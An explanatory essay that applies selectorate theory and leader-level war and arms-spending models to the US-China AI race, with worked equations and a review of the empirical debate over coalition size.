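# How leaders' need to stay in office shapes the AI race in democracies and autocracies

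## Leaders, states and the AI race

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable AI systems first. Private companies do most of the building, while governments, especially those of the United States and China, see the outcome as a matter of national power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and artificial superintelligence would go far beyond that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many observers now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. They also warn that hurrying is dangerous because a rival may overtake anyway, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of the systems they build.

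Leaders sign the budgets and export orders that speed up or slow down a country's AI development, but most writing on the subject describes the choice to hurry or hold back as one that countries make. A leader is the person who holds the top executive office and can lose it. Political survival means staying in office and, in some regimes, staying alive and free after leaving it. To survive, a leader has to reward supporters, escape blame and claim credit, and these needs can pull AI policy away from what would serve the country. Little published work connects political survival to AI directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from nuclear weapons, war and disaster policy, and some of the links to AI rest on reasoning alone.

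### Race posture

Race posture is how a government competes on AI. It consists of the money and computing power the government commits, the speed it allows, the accident risk it accepts, and its willingness to agree to limits. These can vary independently. A government might spend heavily and still insist on slow, well-tested releases, or spend almost nothing and let its companies go as fast as they like.

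The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is an example of an extreme posture. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, the project took up 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested this was improbable, and the government went ahead with the first test although he and his colleagues were still worried. Uncertainty about Germany's progress towards a bomb had helped to put speed ahead of safety, and unnecessary risks continued even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

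Official language shows that the United States treats AI as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has put it more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

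China's posture is less clear. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" in remarks to the Politburo, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents as part of a zero-sum contest for national survival. Rendall and his co-authors think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US-China race largely a Western fiction. Xi's speech does not settle the question, because he also warned in it of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Budgets, chip purchases and licensing rules are better evidence of China's posture than speeches.

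### The state as a single player

Nearly all formal models of the race treat a state as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. This assumption entered the models gradually. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model from which most later ones derive. Its players are "teams" of developers, and it mentions nations only in a remark about building trust. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

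When no team knows anybody's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure reaches 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the highest enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is one half. Adding a third team raises it to two thirds, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. Surprisingly, if each of two teams with the highest enmity learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

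In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and his colleagues replace the teams with two states. Each state maximises its own expected payoff from the race, and places some value on a rival's safe victory unless enmity is total. The best performer no longer wins for certain. A lead only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. More decisive races are more dangerous in most cases, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the odds of winning. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. When it is lower, openness reduces the danger, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

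*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a related draft marked preliminary, models a race over time. Two states gain knowledge at random intervals, and in each period each state can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Better safety knowledge can raise total risk because it can lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. The most reckless state is often a capable one that trails a hated rival, close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win otherwise. The draft discusses real leaders, such as President Eisenhower, who delegated authority over nuclear weapons to commanders in Europe although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war, but its model treats the state, not the leader, as the decision-maker.

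A later group of models addresses whether states can stop racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. Let x, which is below one half, be the chance that a country on the baseline programme still beats an accelerating rival. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If it is smaller, mutual restraint becomes stable but remains fragile, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, since it will bear the shared cost either way.

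Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by argument. They assume that states are rational and put survival first. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it invites a pre-emptive attack, leaves less time to learn how to control it, and gives whoever controls it enormous power at home. Such states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected the other side to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and propose verification as a way to solve it.

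Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify the same intuition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. If the states are equal, the prize is winner-takes-all (W = 1) and the race is fairly predictable (technological uncertainty σ of 0.1), pausing is worthwhile against a pausing rival once C passes about 1.6, but against a racing rival only once C passes about 8.9. Between those values, a state does better to pause only if it can trust its rival to pause too. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the thresholds change a good deal with the assumed 15%.

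*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, but it also treats each economy as a single decision-maker. In its model, two economies each maximise their own AI capability minus a multiple of the rival's. Disaster does not enter this objective, so safety necessarily falls to the minimum.

### The national benchmark

These models differ in detail but share the same basic logic. Let V be the value to a country of winning the race rather than seeing its rival win, and let D be the damage a disaster would do to it. A country that pursues its own interest takes more risk as V/D rises. Suppose a faster schedule raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by two. The faster schedule is worth it if 0.10 × V exceeds 0.02 × D, which means V is more than a fifth of D.

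The RAND condition has the same form, with A − B in place of V and c in place of D. If a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one, a country does better by accelerating against a cautious rival when V is more than five times D. Roussel and colleagues' W and C play the same role, as does enmity in the older models.

This benchmark reflects only national self-interest, because D leaves out the harm to everyone else. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the American government thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as a loss of control, it builds, and so exposes all of humanity to the 10% risk. Researchers in this field have written a lot about how a country's interests differ from the world's, but much less about how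 a leader's interests differ from the country's.

### What a head of government controls

In the RAND model, countries simply guide what their firms do. Real heads of government have less control. The passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the actual race to AGI as one among mostly US-based companies. A leader who wants to change the national race posture has to influence those companies, or rivals' companies, from outside, and has six main levers for doing so.

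The simplest tool is permission. A government can let firms build data centres, train models and release them, or it can refuse. In practice, governments often give permission by not forbidding what firms do, as in the Trump administration's stated aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Subsidies lower firms' costs. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make semiconductors in the US and bars them from investing in new factories for the most advanced chips in China or Russia. The Chinese state has also put money into its own chip industry. Governments can use procurement, their own buying, to reward speed or caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a model by Naude and Dimitri in which public purchasing lowers the risk of a race.

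Export controls limit what a rival can buy, as when the United States tightened its limits on semiconductor sales to China in 2022. Regulation applies at home. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Treaties bind several governments at once, but for frontier AI they remain mostly an aspiration. The declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 raised concerns about catastrophic risk but imposed no obligations.

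Leaders control some of these levers more directly than others. A president can sign an executive order alone, but the CHIPS Act needed Congress. Companies also put pressure on leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against particular regulations, such as those on copyrighted material, saying they would hurt America's chances against China. Companies that profit from a fast race thus supply some of the arguments leaders use to judge V and D.

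### Why a leader's sums may differ

Roussel and colleagues admit that their model leaves out politics inside the state. They write that the ruling party in the United States, which has a four-year presidential cycle, is "playing a strategic game to retain executive power," and that short-term choices made for that purpose may contradict the nation's long-term interest. They leave the problem to future work.

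The reasons to expect a difference are simple, though so far they are theoretical arguments, not findings about AI. A country gains from a safer or richer future whenever it comes, but a leader gains most from what arrives before the next election or party congress. An accident may happen under a successor, so it may matter less to the current leader. A contract or licence can go to people whose support the leader needs, which benefits the leader even if it adds nothing to V. Selectorate theory, which explains policy by the number of supporters a leader must keep, builds on this last point. With the figures above, a government that put the cost of catastrophe at 3 would pause if its rival paused, while a leader whose personal cost was 1 would race.

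These arguments do not establish whether leaders will take more or less risk than their country would want. A leader who expects to be blamed for an accident may be more careful than the country would want. Treating the state as a single actor is also fairly reasonable where the stakes are highest, because human extinction would kill the leader too, and foreign conquest usually ends a leader's career. The interests of leader and country are more likely to differ over disasters that are smaller, later or easier to blame on someone else.

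Some historical cases fit both accounts. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then pushed the programme forward. They read this as a state learning that its rival was close, but it fits equally well with a president reacting to public embarrassment.

How much a leader's interests count depends on regime type, meaning the rules by which leaders gain and lose power. In a democracy, leaders win office in competitive elections and can lose it the same way. Authoritarian systems lack such elections. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives the common definition of authoritarianism as limited political pluralism, competition or accountable executive authority. Among these systems, a party regime is one in which a ruling party controls access to high office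 and its senior figures can restrain or replace the leader. In a monarchy, power passes within a ruling family, whose members the king must satisfy. A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one person dominates the party, the army and the state.

Real governments do not fit neatly into these categories. China has the institutions of a party regime, yet Katzke and Futerman name Xi alongside Vladimir Putin as an example of extreme concentration of power.

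Emery-Xu and colleagues represent regime type in their race model as a number, assuming that democracies consider a disaster worse than autocracies do. They cite work on military conflict, where democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties, but offer no evidence that elected leaders fear an AI accident more than dictators do. In the model, autocracies therefore make a race riskier, partly because a democracy cuts its own safety when it faces an autocratic rival.

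## How the size of a leader's coalition shapes policy

Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. Selectorate theory offers a reason why regimes might choose differently even if elected leaders are no kinder or wiser than dictators.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the formal model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and the same four political scientists expanded it into a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, a year later. They wrote about taxation, corruption, economic growth and war, so any application to AI is an inference from their theory, not a finding based on evidence about AI.

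### Supporters and what leaders give them

The theory describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a mass democracy this is the electorate, and in a single-party state it is the people whose party or military rank gives them a chance to help install or remove a leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. An elected president may need about half the voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals and party bosses. A dictatorship with universal suffrage and rigged elections has a small coalition but a very large selectorate, because almost anyone could in principle join the inner circle. In a monarchy both groups are small.

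Leaders win support with public goods, which benefit everyone in the country, and private goods, which they can give to supporters and withhold from others. The rule of law is a public good, and a state-granted monopoly is a private one. Most policies combine the two. National defence protects everyone but also makes money for contractors, and how much they make depends on whether the government puts contracts out to bid or hands them to friends. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there bought crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and offered cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to keep production up. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help.

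Suppose a leader has $1,000, and that spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to everyone in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are equally good for supporters when she needs 50 of them, since each would get $20. A leader with a larger coalition chooses the public good because private rewards become an expensive way to buy support, not because she is more generous.

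Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) turn this into a simple rule. Suppose a public good costs p and is worth 1 to each person, and a leader has a sum Δ to spend on W supporters. Each supporter gets (Δ − p)/W + 1 if the leader provides the good and Δ/W if not, so the leader provides it when p is less than W. The size of the population does not matter, so a leader who needs only 10 supporters will not provide a good that costs 11, even if it is worth 1 to each of a million people. AI safety testing that protected a whole country would face the same problem.

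### Why supporters stay loyal

In the 2002 model, a leader faces a new challenger in each round of a contest that repeats without end. The leader has revenue R each round. She chooses a coalition, decides how much of the public good to provide and how much private reward to give each member, and keeps whatever is left. The challenger then makes an offer to his own coalition, and he has to win over at least one member of hers. Everyone in the selectorate chooses between the two at the same time. The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of his coalition choose him. The winner delivers what he or she promised, and the next round begins.

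Members of the selectorate also have personal leanings towards particular candidates, such as friendship or a shared ideology, which the model calls affinities. Everyone knows who likes the current leader, but nobody knows who will like the challenger until he is in office. He then rebuilds his coalition around the people who like him most, so someone who defected to help him into power may soon lose their place. Since nobody can tell beforehand whom he will keep, a defector's chance of keeping a place is W/S, where W is the number of places in the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate.

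Supporters have a reason to stay with the current leader because a successor may drop them, an incentive called the loyalty norm. If there are 1,000 candidates, a defector has a 1% chance of keeping a place in a new coalition of 10 and a 50% chance in a coalition of 500. The leader already knows who her loyal supporters are and can credibly promise to keep them. A challenger can offer them more money now, but he can't credibly promise to keep them once he takes power.

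### The price of staying in office

The model uses this comparison to calculate how much the leader must spend. Let m be the leader's total spending on both kinds of goods in each round. Let v(m,W) be a supporter's welfare when the leader spends m in the way that best suits a coalition of size W, and u(m,W) the welfare of an outsider, who gets only the public goods. Patience, d, is the weight people give to the next round's benefits relative to this round's. With d = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

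A loyal supporter gets v(m,W) in every round. The best a challenger can do is promise to spend all the revenue, which gives a defector v(R,W) for one round. After that the challenger is an ordinary incumbent who also spends m, so the defector gets v(m,W) with probability W/S and u(m,W) with probability 1 − W/S. The leader spends just enough to make loyalty and defection equally attractive. When affinities are close to zero, that gives:

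(1 − dW/S) v(m,W) = (1 − d) v(R,W) + d(1 − W/S) u(m,W)

The left side is the value of staying in the coalition, reduced because a defector might keep a place anyway. The first term on the right is the one-off gain from defecting, and the second is the risk of ending up outside it.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, a leader spends more when the winning coalition (W) is larger, because a defector then has a better chance of a place in the challenger's coalition and exclusion is less painful. She also spends more when the country has more resources (R), because a challenger can offer more. She spends less when the selectorate (S) is larger, because a defector's prospects are worse. She also spends less when supporters are more patient (d), because they care more about future rounds, in which she has the advantage.

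For example, suppose a supporter's welfare is √x + √g, where x is the amount of the public good and g is the private reward to each supporter. Suppose also that the public good costs 100 per unit, d is 0.9 and S is 1,000.

The leader first chooses the mix of private and public spending. She gets the most welfare from her budget when the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount, which means that 1/(100√x) equals 1/(W√g). Combining this with her budget, 100x + Wg = m, gives a private share of 100/(100 + W), which is 91% with 10 supporters and 17% with 500. An outsider's welfare is W/(W + 100) of a supporter's, or one eleventh with 10 supporters and five sixths with 500.

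Next comes the total. Because of the square roots, v(m,W) equals √(m/R) times v(R,W). Putting this into the condition and dividing by v(R,W) gives:

√(m/R) × [1 − dW/S − d(1 − W/S) × W/(W + 100)] = 1 − d

With W = 10 the bracket is 0.991 − 0.081 = 0.91. The square root of m/R is therefore 0.1/0.91, or 0.11, and the leader spends about 1.2% of revenue. With W = 500 the bracket is 0.55 − 0.375 = 0.175, the square root is 0.57, and she spends about 33%. The same steps give these figures for other coalitions:

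| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Share of revenue spent | Private share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 3.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.9% | 50% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 12% | 29% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 17% |

If revenue is 1 million, the leader with 10 supporters gives each of them about 1,100 in private rewards, spends another 1,100 on the public good and keeps about 988,000. The leader with 500 supporters gives each of them about 109 and spends about 272,000 on the public good, nearly 250 times as much as the first leader. Both leaders have to spend more if their supporters are less patient. If d falls to 0.5, the first has to spend 28% of revenue and the second 85%.

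These percentages are not forecasts, because the model treats revenue as a fixed sum that arrives whatever the leader does, while real governments have to pay for police and tax collectors before they can pocket anything. The four political scientists have extended the model to let leaders set taxes. In that version, leaders with small coalitions tax heavily and compensate their few supporters, while leaders with large coalitions keep taxes lower because their own supporters pay those taxes.

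### Who wants a larger coalition

In the model, leaders want a small W and a large S, which is roughly what universal suffrage with rigged elections provides. People outside the coalition want the opposite, since they receive only public goods. For supporters, adding members to a small coalition dilutes everyone's share, but past a certain size it also weakens the loyalty norm enough to make the leader spend more on all of them. In the worked example, supporters do worst when there are about 50 of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain how monarchies open up. A king and his court both want to keep a small court small, but once it has grown past the size at which courtiers do worst, they gain from letting in more people.

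The effects of coalition size (W) and selectorate size (S) reverse once W is larger than about half of S. If a challenger needs the support of 700 of 1,000 people, 301 loyal ones can stop him, so the leader needs to reward only 301. If he needs 800, she needs to reward only 201, and she relies more on private goods. The four political scientists suspect that this is why systems requiring such large majorities are rare.

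The model is weakest on how long leaders last, because in equilibrium the incumbent always survives. To predict anything about tenure, it needs the added assumption that leaders use the money they keep as a reserve for buying loyalty in a crisis. This fits the record to some extent. Autocrats stay in office about twice as long on average as democratic leaders, and their risk of losing power falls after the first few years, when supporters have learned whether they are safe. A review of the book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, concludes that good policy can often shorten a leader's time in office.

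### Trying harder in war

The theory's best-known application, to war, is also the one closest to an AI race. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) uses the theory to explain several findings about democracies and war, most famously that democracies rarely fight each other.

Victory is largely a public good, so the $1,000 example applies again. Suppose spending the whole sum on the army would raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and victory would be worth $100 to each person in the country. The extra spending is then worth $20 to each of them. A leader with 10 supporters does better to give them $100 each and fight with what she already has, while a leader with 100 supporters, who could give them only $10 each, does better to spend the money on the war. Leaders of large coalitions therefore try harder once they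 are fighting.

Leaders with large coalitions are also more careful about which wars they start. Their supporters benefit mainly from the results of policy, so they have less reason to keep a leader who loses a war. A dictator who loses may still be able to keep the generals' support by paying them. Democratic leaders are therefore likely to start only the wars they expect to win, and other governments are likely to hesitate to attack democracies because they will fight hard. Two democracies in a dispute would both expect a hard fight and a poor chance of winning, so both would have a reason to settle.

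If winning an AI race resembles winning a war, leaders with large coalitions should commit more money and computing power than leaders with small ones once they believe they are in a race. The argument that these leaders choose contests they expect to win applies less well to AI. Leaders decide whether to start a war, but companies were building AI before most heads of government paid attention, and no leader can easily choose a weaker rival to race against.

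The theory does not settle how much accident risk a leader with a large coalition will accept. National victory and safety from disaster are both public goods, so she has reason to care about both. In the national benchmark, a larger coalition raises the weight she puts on V, the value of winning, and on D, the damage from a disaster. If both rise in the same proportion, V/D stays the same and so does the risk she finds worth taking. The assumption in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model that democracies dread disaster more therefore needs some further reason why a larger coalition would raise D proportionally more than V.

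### Objections to the model

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that some of these predictions depend on "a few peculiar modeling choices" that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. They show that without those choices, the theory does not unambiguously predict a democratic peace, or even that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods to stay in office. This affects the claims that matter most for an AI race, because both the "try harder" argument and the expectation that democracies will fund safety assume that large coalitions favour public goods.

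The fall in private spending from 91% to 17% in the worked case depends on the assumption that welfare is the sum of the square roots of x and g. If welfare is instead the sum of their logarithms, the leader spends half her budget on each kind of good whatever the size of the coalition. As the 2002 article predicts, the amount of public good still rises relative to each supporter's private reward when the coalition grows, but the size of the effect depends on an assumption about tastes that nobody has measured.

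To remove a leader in the model, a challenger has to assemble a full coalition of his own, so breaking up the leader's coalition is not enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that without this rule, leaders would recruit more supporters than they need, as insurance against a few defections. Coups do not always follow the rule, since plotters can bring down a government before they agree on who will replace it.

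Another objection is that W/S may be far too low an estimate of a defector's chance of keeping a place in the coalition. The political scientist Jessica Weeks points out that senior figures often have power of their own and can keep it when a ruler falls. If so, the loyalty norm is weaker. In the worked case, giving each of the 10 supporters a one-in-two chance of keeping a place raises the leader's spending from 1.2% to 3.9% of revenue. She still keeps about 96%, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

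### Does the evidence support it?

The 2003 book tested the theory on dozens of outcomes, from economic growth to clean water, and coalition size seemed to explain most of them. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a flaw in the statistics. The book's measure of W has a correlation of about 0.8 with standard measures of democracy, which raises the question of whether W explains anything beyond democracy. An ordinary regression would include both and estimate the separate effect of each. The book instead used only the part of the democracy score that W and S could not predict. This credited W with everything the two measures had in common, and Clarke and Stone prove that the estimate for W is exactly what it would be if democracy had been left out.

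Of the 70 estimates Clarke and Stone corrected, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too large. The corrected estimate for government spending is a particular problem for the theory, because the model's most basic prediction is that large-coalition leaders have to spend more. In the book, spending as a share of national income rose with W. In the corrected version, it fell with W, and the relationship was statistically significant.

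Some of the original estimates can be defended without defending the method. In Clarke and Stone's test of savings, for example, the estimated effect of W fell from 12.64 to −2.58 once they included democracy and income properly. Correcting for income lowered the estimate by about 23, and correcting for democracy raised it by about 8. But if larger coalitions make countries richer, as the theory holds, then adjusting for income removes part of the effect the test was meant to measure. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues made a similar argument to Clarke and Stone about democracy, which they said is itself a result of coalition size. Clarke and Stone reply that ordinary regression is still the right tool in that situation, unless unmeasured causes affect both democracy and the outcome, and that the book's method does not solve that problem either.

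Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and their two original co-authors replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. Their new tests dropped the flawed technique and controlled for the aspects of democracy that W does not measure. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other aspects did.

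The reply restores a good deal of the evidence, but the theory's inventors ran the tests themselves and had to decide which parts of democracy belong to W, which is hard to do neutrally. They build their index of W, which has only five possible values, from a standard dataset on political regimes. It uses items such as whether the contest for the top job is open and competitive, which many people would simply call democracy. When Clarke and Stone used a different measure of W/S, drawn from G. Bingham Powell's work on elections, 10 results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and 2 supported it. Clarke and Stone also accept that the theory may be right and the data at fault.

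For AI policy, the difference between "large coalition" and "democracy" matters mostly outside democracies. If coalition size shapes policy, a dictator who answers to hundreds of officials should govern differently from one who answers to ten. The theory adds little to the familiar contrast between elected and unelected governments if policy depends on democracy instead.

### Counting a coalition

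W is hard to count even in democracies. *The Logic of Political Survival* treats about half of the electorate as typical, but a prime minister may need far fewer people. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, quotes the theory's founders calculating W for a parliament with two parties and single-member districts. The prime minister needs half of the legislators, each of whom needs about half of the votes in their district, so W is a quarter of the selectorate or less. The founders' early statistical work did not distinguish between kinds of parliamentary system. In the worked case, reducing W from half to a quarter cuts the leader's spending from 33% of revenue to 12%, a larger change than the five-step index could pick up.

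The theory is harder still to apply to dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, discuss it in a study of why communist regimes such as China and Vietnam have lasted. The later article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts where formal institutions for changing leaders are missing or make no difference. Counting the people with a formal vote doesn't help much if the vote has never decided anything.

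China's selectorate could be the whole Communist Party, with about 100 million members, or the Central Committee, whose roughly 200 full members formally elect the top leaders. This ambiguity hardly matters in the worked case. With 10 essential supporters, enlarging the selectorate from 100 to 1,000 lowers the leader's spending only from 1.4% to 1.2% of revenue, because a defector already has little chance of a place in a challenger's coalition. Uncertainty about the number of essential supporters, W, matters much more. If Xi Jinping needs 100 supporters rather than 10, he has to spend three times as much, and half of the spending goes to public goods instead of a tenth.

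Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since proposed a new indicator of coalition size to replace the five-point scale. Finer measurement would help distinguish a prime minister's coalition from a president's, but it cannot identify the people whose desertion would bring down Xi. That depends on private loyalties inside the party and the army, which outsiders usually learn about only after a leader falls.

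## A race between leaders instead of states

Economists and political scientists have built several models of war and arms spending in which two rival leaders each worry about keeping power at home. These models are useful for studying an AI race because they replace the country's stakes, V and D, with those of the leader who decides.

### Political bias

War destroys wealth, so two countries that know each other's strength should do better by agreeing on a payment than by fighting. Jackson and Morelli argue in *Political Bias and War* (2007) that some fight anyway because the person who decides may get a larger share of the country's gains than of its losses. Suppose a ruler controls 10% of the national wealth, and so bears 10% of any loss, but would take 30% of the spoils of victory. Relative to losses, gains count three times as much for him as for the country.

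Jackson and Morelli measure a leader's political bias by dividing the leader's ratio of gains to losses from a risky policy by the country's ratio. A leader whose ratio is three times the country's has a bias of 3, and one whose incentives match the country's has a bias of 1. Besides money, a leader may gain personal glory, benefits for friends' companies, or an easier re-election in wartime. Bias can fall below 1, for example when an elected leader expects to lose office after a defeat and so gives extra weight to the losses.

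In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. The war costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country would gain 20 and lose 30 by fighting, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias above 1.5 attacks, because he values the gain of 20 more than the loss of 30.

A payment can prevent this war. A leader with a bias of 3 would keep the peace in return for a payment of 10, which he also counts at three times its value. An unbiased leader on the other side expects a net loss of 10 from a war and would pay that much to avoid it. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment satisfies them both and they fight.

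Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never go to war if they can pay each other and commit to peace afterwards. Without the commitment, a country might take the payment, which makes it richer and perhaps stronger, and attack anyway. They offer this result as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that elected leaders tend to be less biased. Two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war.

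But citizens do not always want an unbiased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. In every equilibrium that avoids war, both leaders have a bias of at least 1, and at least one has a bias above 1. If citizens have to choose their leaders before they know how much a war would bring in, some of these choices end in war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who rule for a long time and finds that a country able to select its leader always picks one biased towards war.

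An AI race could reward a reckless reputation in the same way. A government that seemed ready to skip safety testing might be able to get looser chip export controls in return for slowing down. This is conjecture, since both papers are about war.

Jackson and Morelli see their model as complementary to selectorate theory because it focuses on how a leader bargains with other countries. In their model, citizens may choose a biased leader because he can extract payments from other countries. Selectorate theory suggests that bias can also come from what a leader owes supporters at home.

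### Elections and arms spending

Elections can change a leader's incentives even if nobody votes on foreign policy. *Political Institutions and War Initiation* (Garfinkel, 2010) models a government that divides its revenue between arms and peaceful investment. Arms bought today win resources for the country later, and two parties disagree about whether to spend those resources on, say, schools or roads.

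Suppose the incumbent values a dollar spent on schools at 80 cents and a dollar spent on roads at 20 cents, and has an even chance of losing the next election. A dollar won with arms is worth 50 cents to her on average, because the other party may get to spend it on roads. A dictator with the same tastes, who is certain to stay in power, values that dollar at 80 cents, so he has more reason to buy arms.

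Checks and balances have the opposite effect. Garfinkel assumes that they help a government to raise money, so a well-established democracy can spend every dollar it taxes, while a dictator has to tax more than a dollar to spend one. With the figures above, the two effects cancel when the dictator has to tax $1.60 to spend $1. If he has to tax more than that, the democracy arms more heavily than he does. In her model, uncertain elections also make a democracy more peaceful, but its ability to raise money makes it less so, and wars between a democracy and an autocracy are no rarer than wars between two autocracies.

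If the benefits of AI spending take years to arrive, the same reasoning suggests that elected leaders will spend less on the race, because a rival party may be in office by then. This is the opposite of the "try harder" argument, because in Garfinkel's model the result of a conflict doesn't affect whether a leader stays in office. Bausch (2015), in *Democracy, war effort, and the systemic democratic peace*, used a computer simulation in which it does. The leaders bargain, sometimes fight, share the winnings among their supporters and then face reselection. The democratic leaders put more resources into wars than the autocrats, and more than the Nash equilibrium, the level at which neither side could gain by changing its own effort.

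Whether elected leaders try harder in an AI race therefore probably depends on how much voters care about who is ahead. If voters decide mainly on prices and wages, Garfinkel's argument may apply better.

### What happens to leaders who lose power

Leaving office is much worse for some leaders than for others. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, distinguishes leaders who leave because of ill health, by the regular procedure, or because others remove them irregularly, as in a coup. He argues that the way leaders leave significantly affects what happens to them afterwards.

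Garfinkel summarises a model that Alexandre Debs and Goemans built around this difference in 2010. Autocrats usually lose power more violently than elected leaders, so they have more to fear from losing it. Their survival also depends more on how a conflict turns out, because they stay in power through the army and other means of coercion, whose strength also helps decide conflicts abroad. For both reasons, an elected leader risks less by making concessions to a rival, which may help to explain peace between democracies.

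This contradicts selectorate theory, in which a dictator can survive a defeat as long as he keeps paying his generals. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, one of the empirical studies behind the disagreement, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that political institutions strongly affect what leaders gain or lose from conflict. They also found that war does not necessarily leave leaders worse off, even though it destroys wealth and so leaves their countries worse off than a settlement would.

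Garfinkel also describes a model by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2007) in which the leader of a limited democracy tends to be more aggressive than either a dictator or the leader of a full democracy, because he has to please people who are more hawkish than the average citizen. Full democracies respond to aggression with aggression, but their voters dismiss a leader who attacks without cause.

If Debs and Goemans are right, an elected leader should find it easier to sign a treaty that limits AI development, because she can give up a lead and stay in office, and can live comfortably if she loses office. A dictator who fears a coup would resist the same treaty. These inferences extend an argument about war, and no study has tested them on an AI agreement.

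### Race models without selectorates

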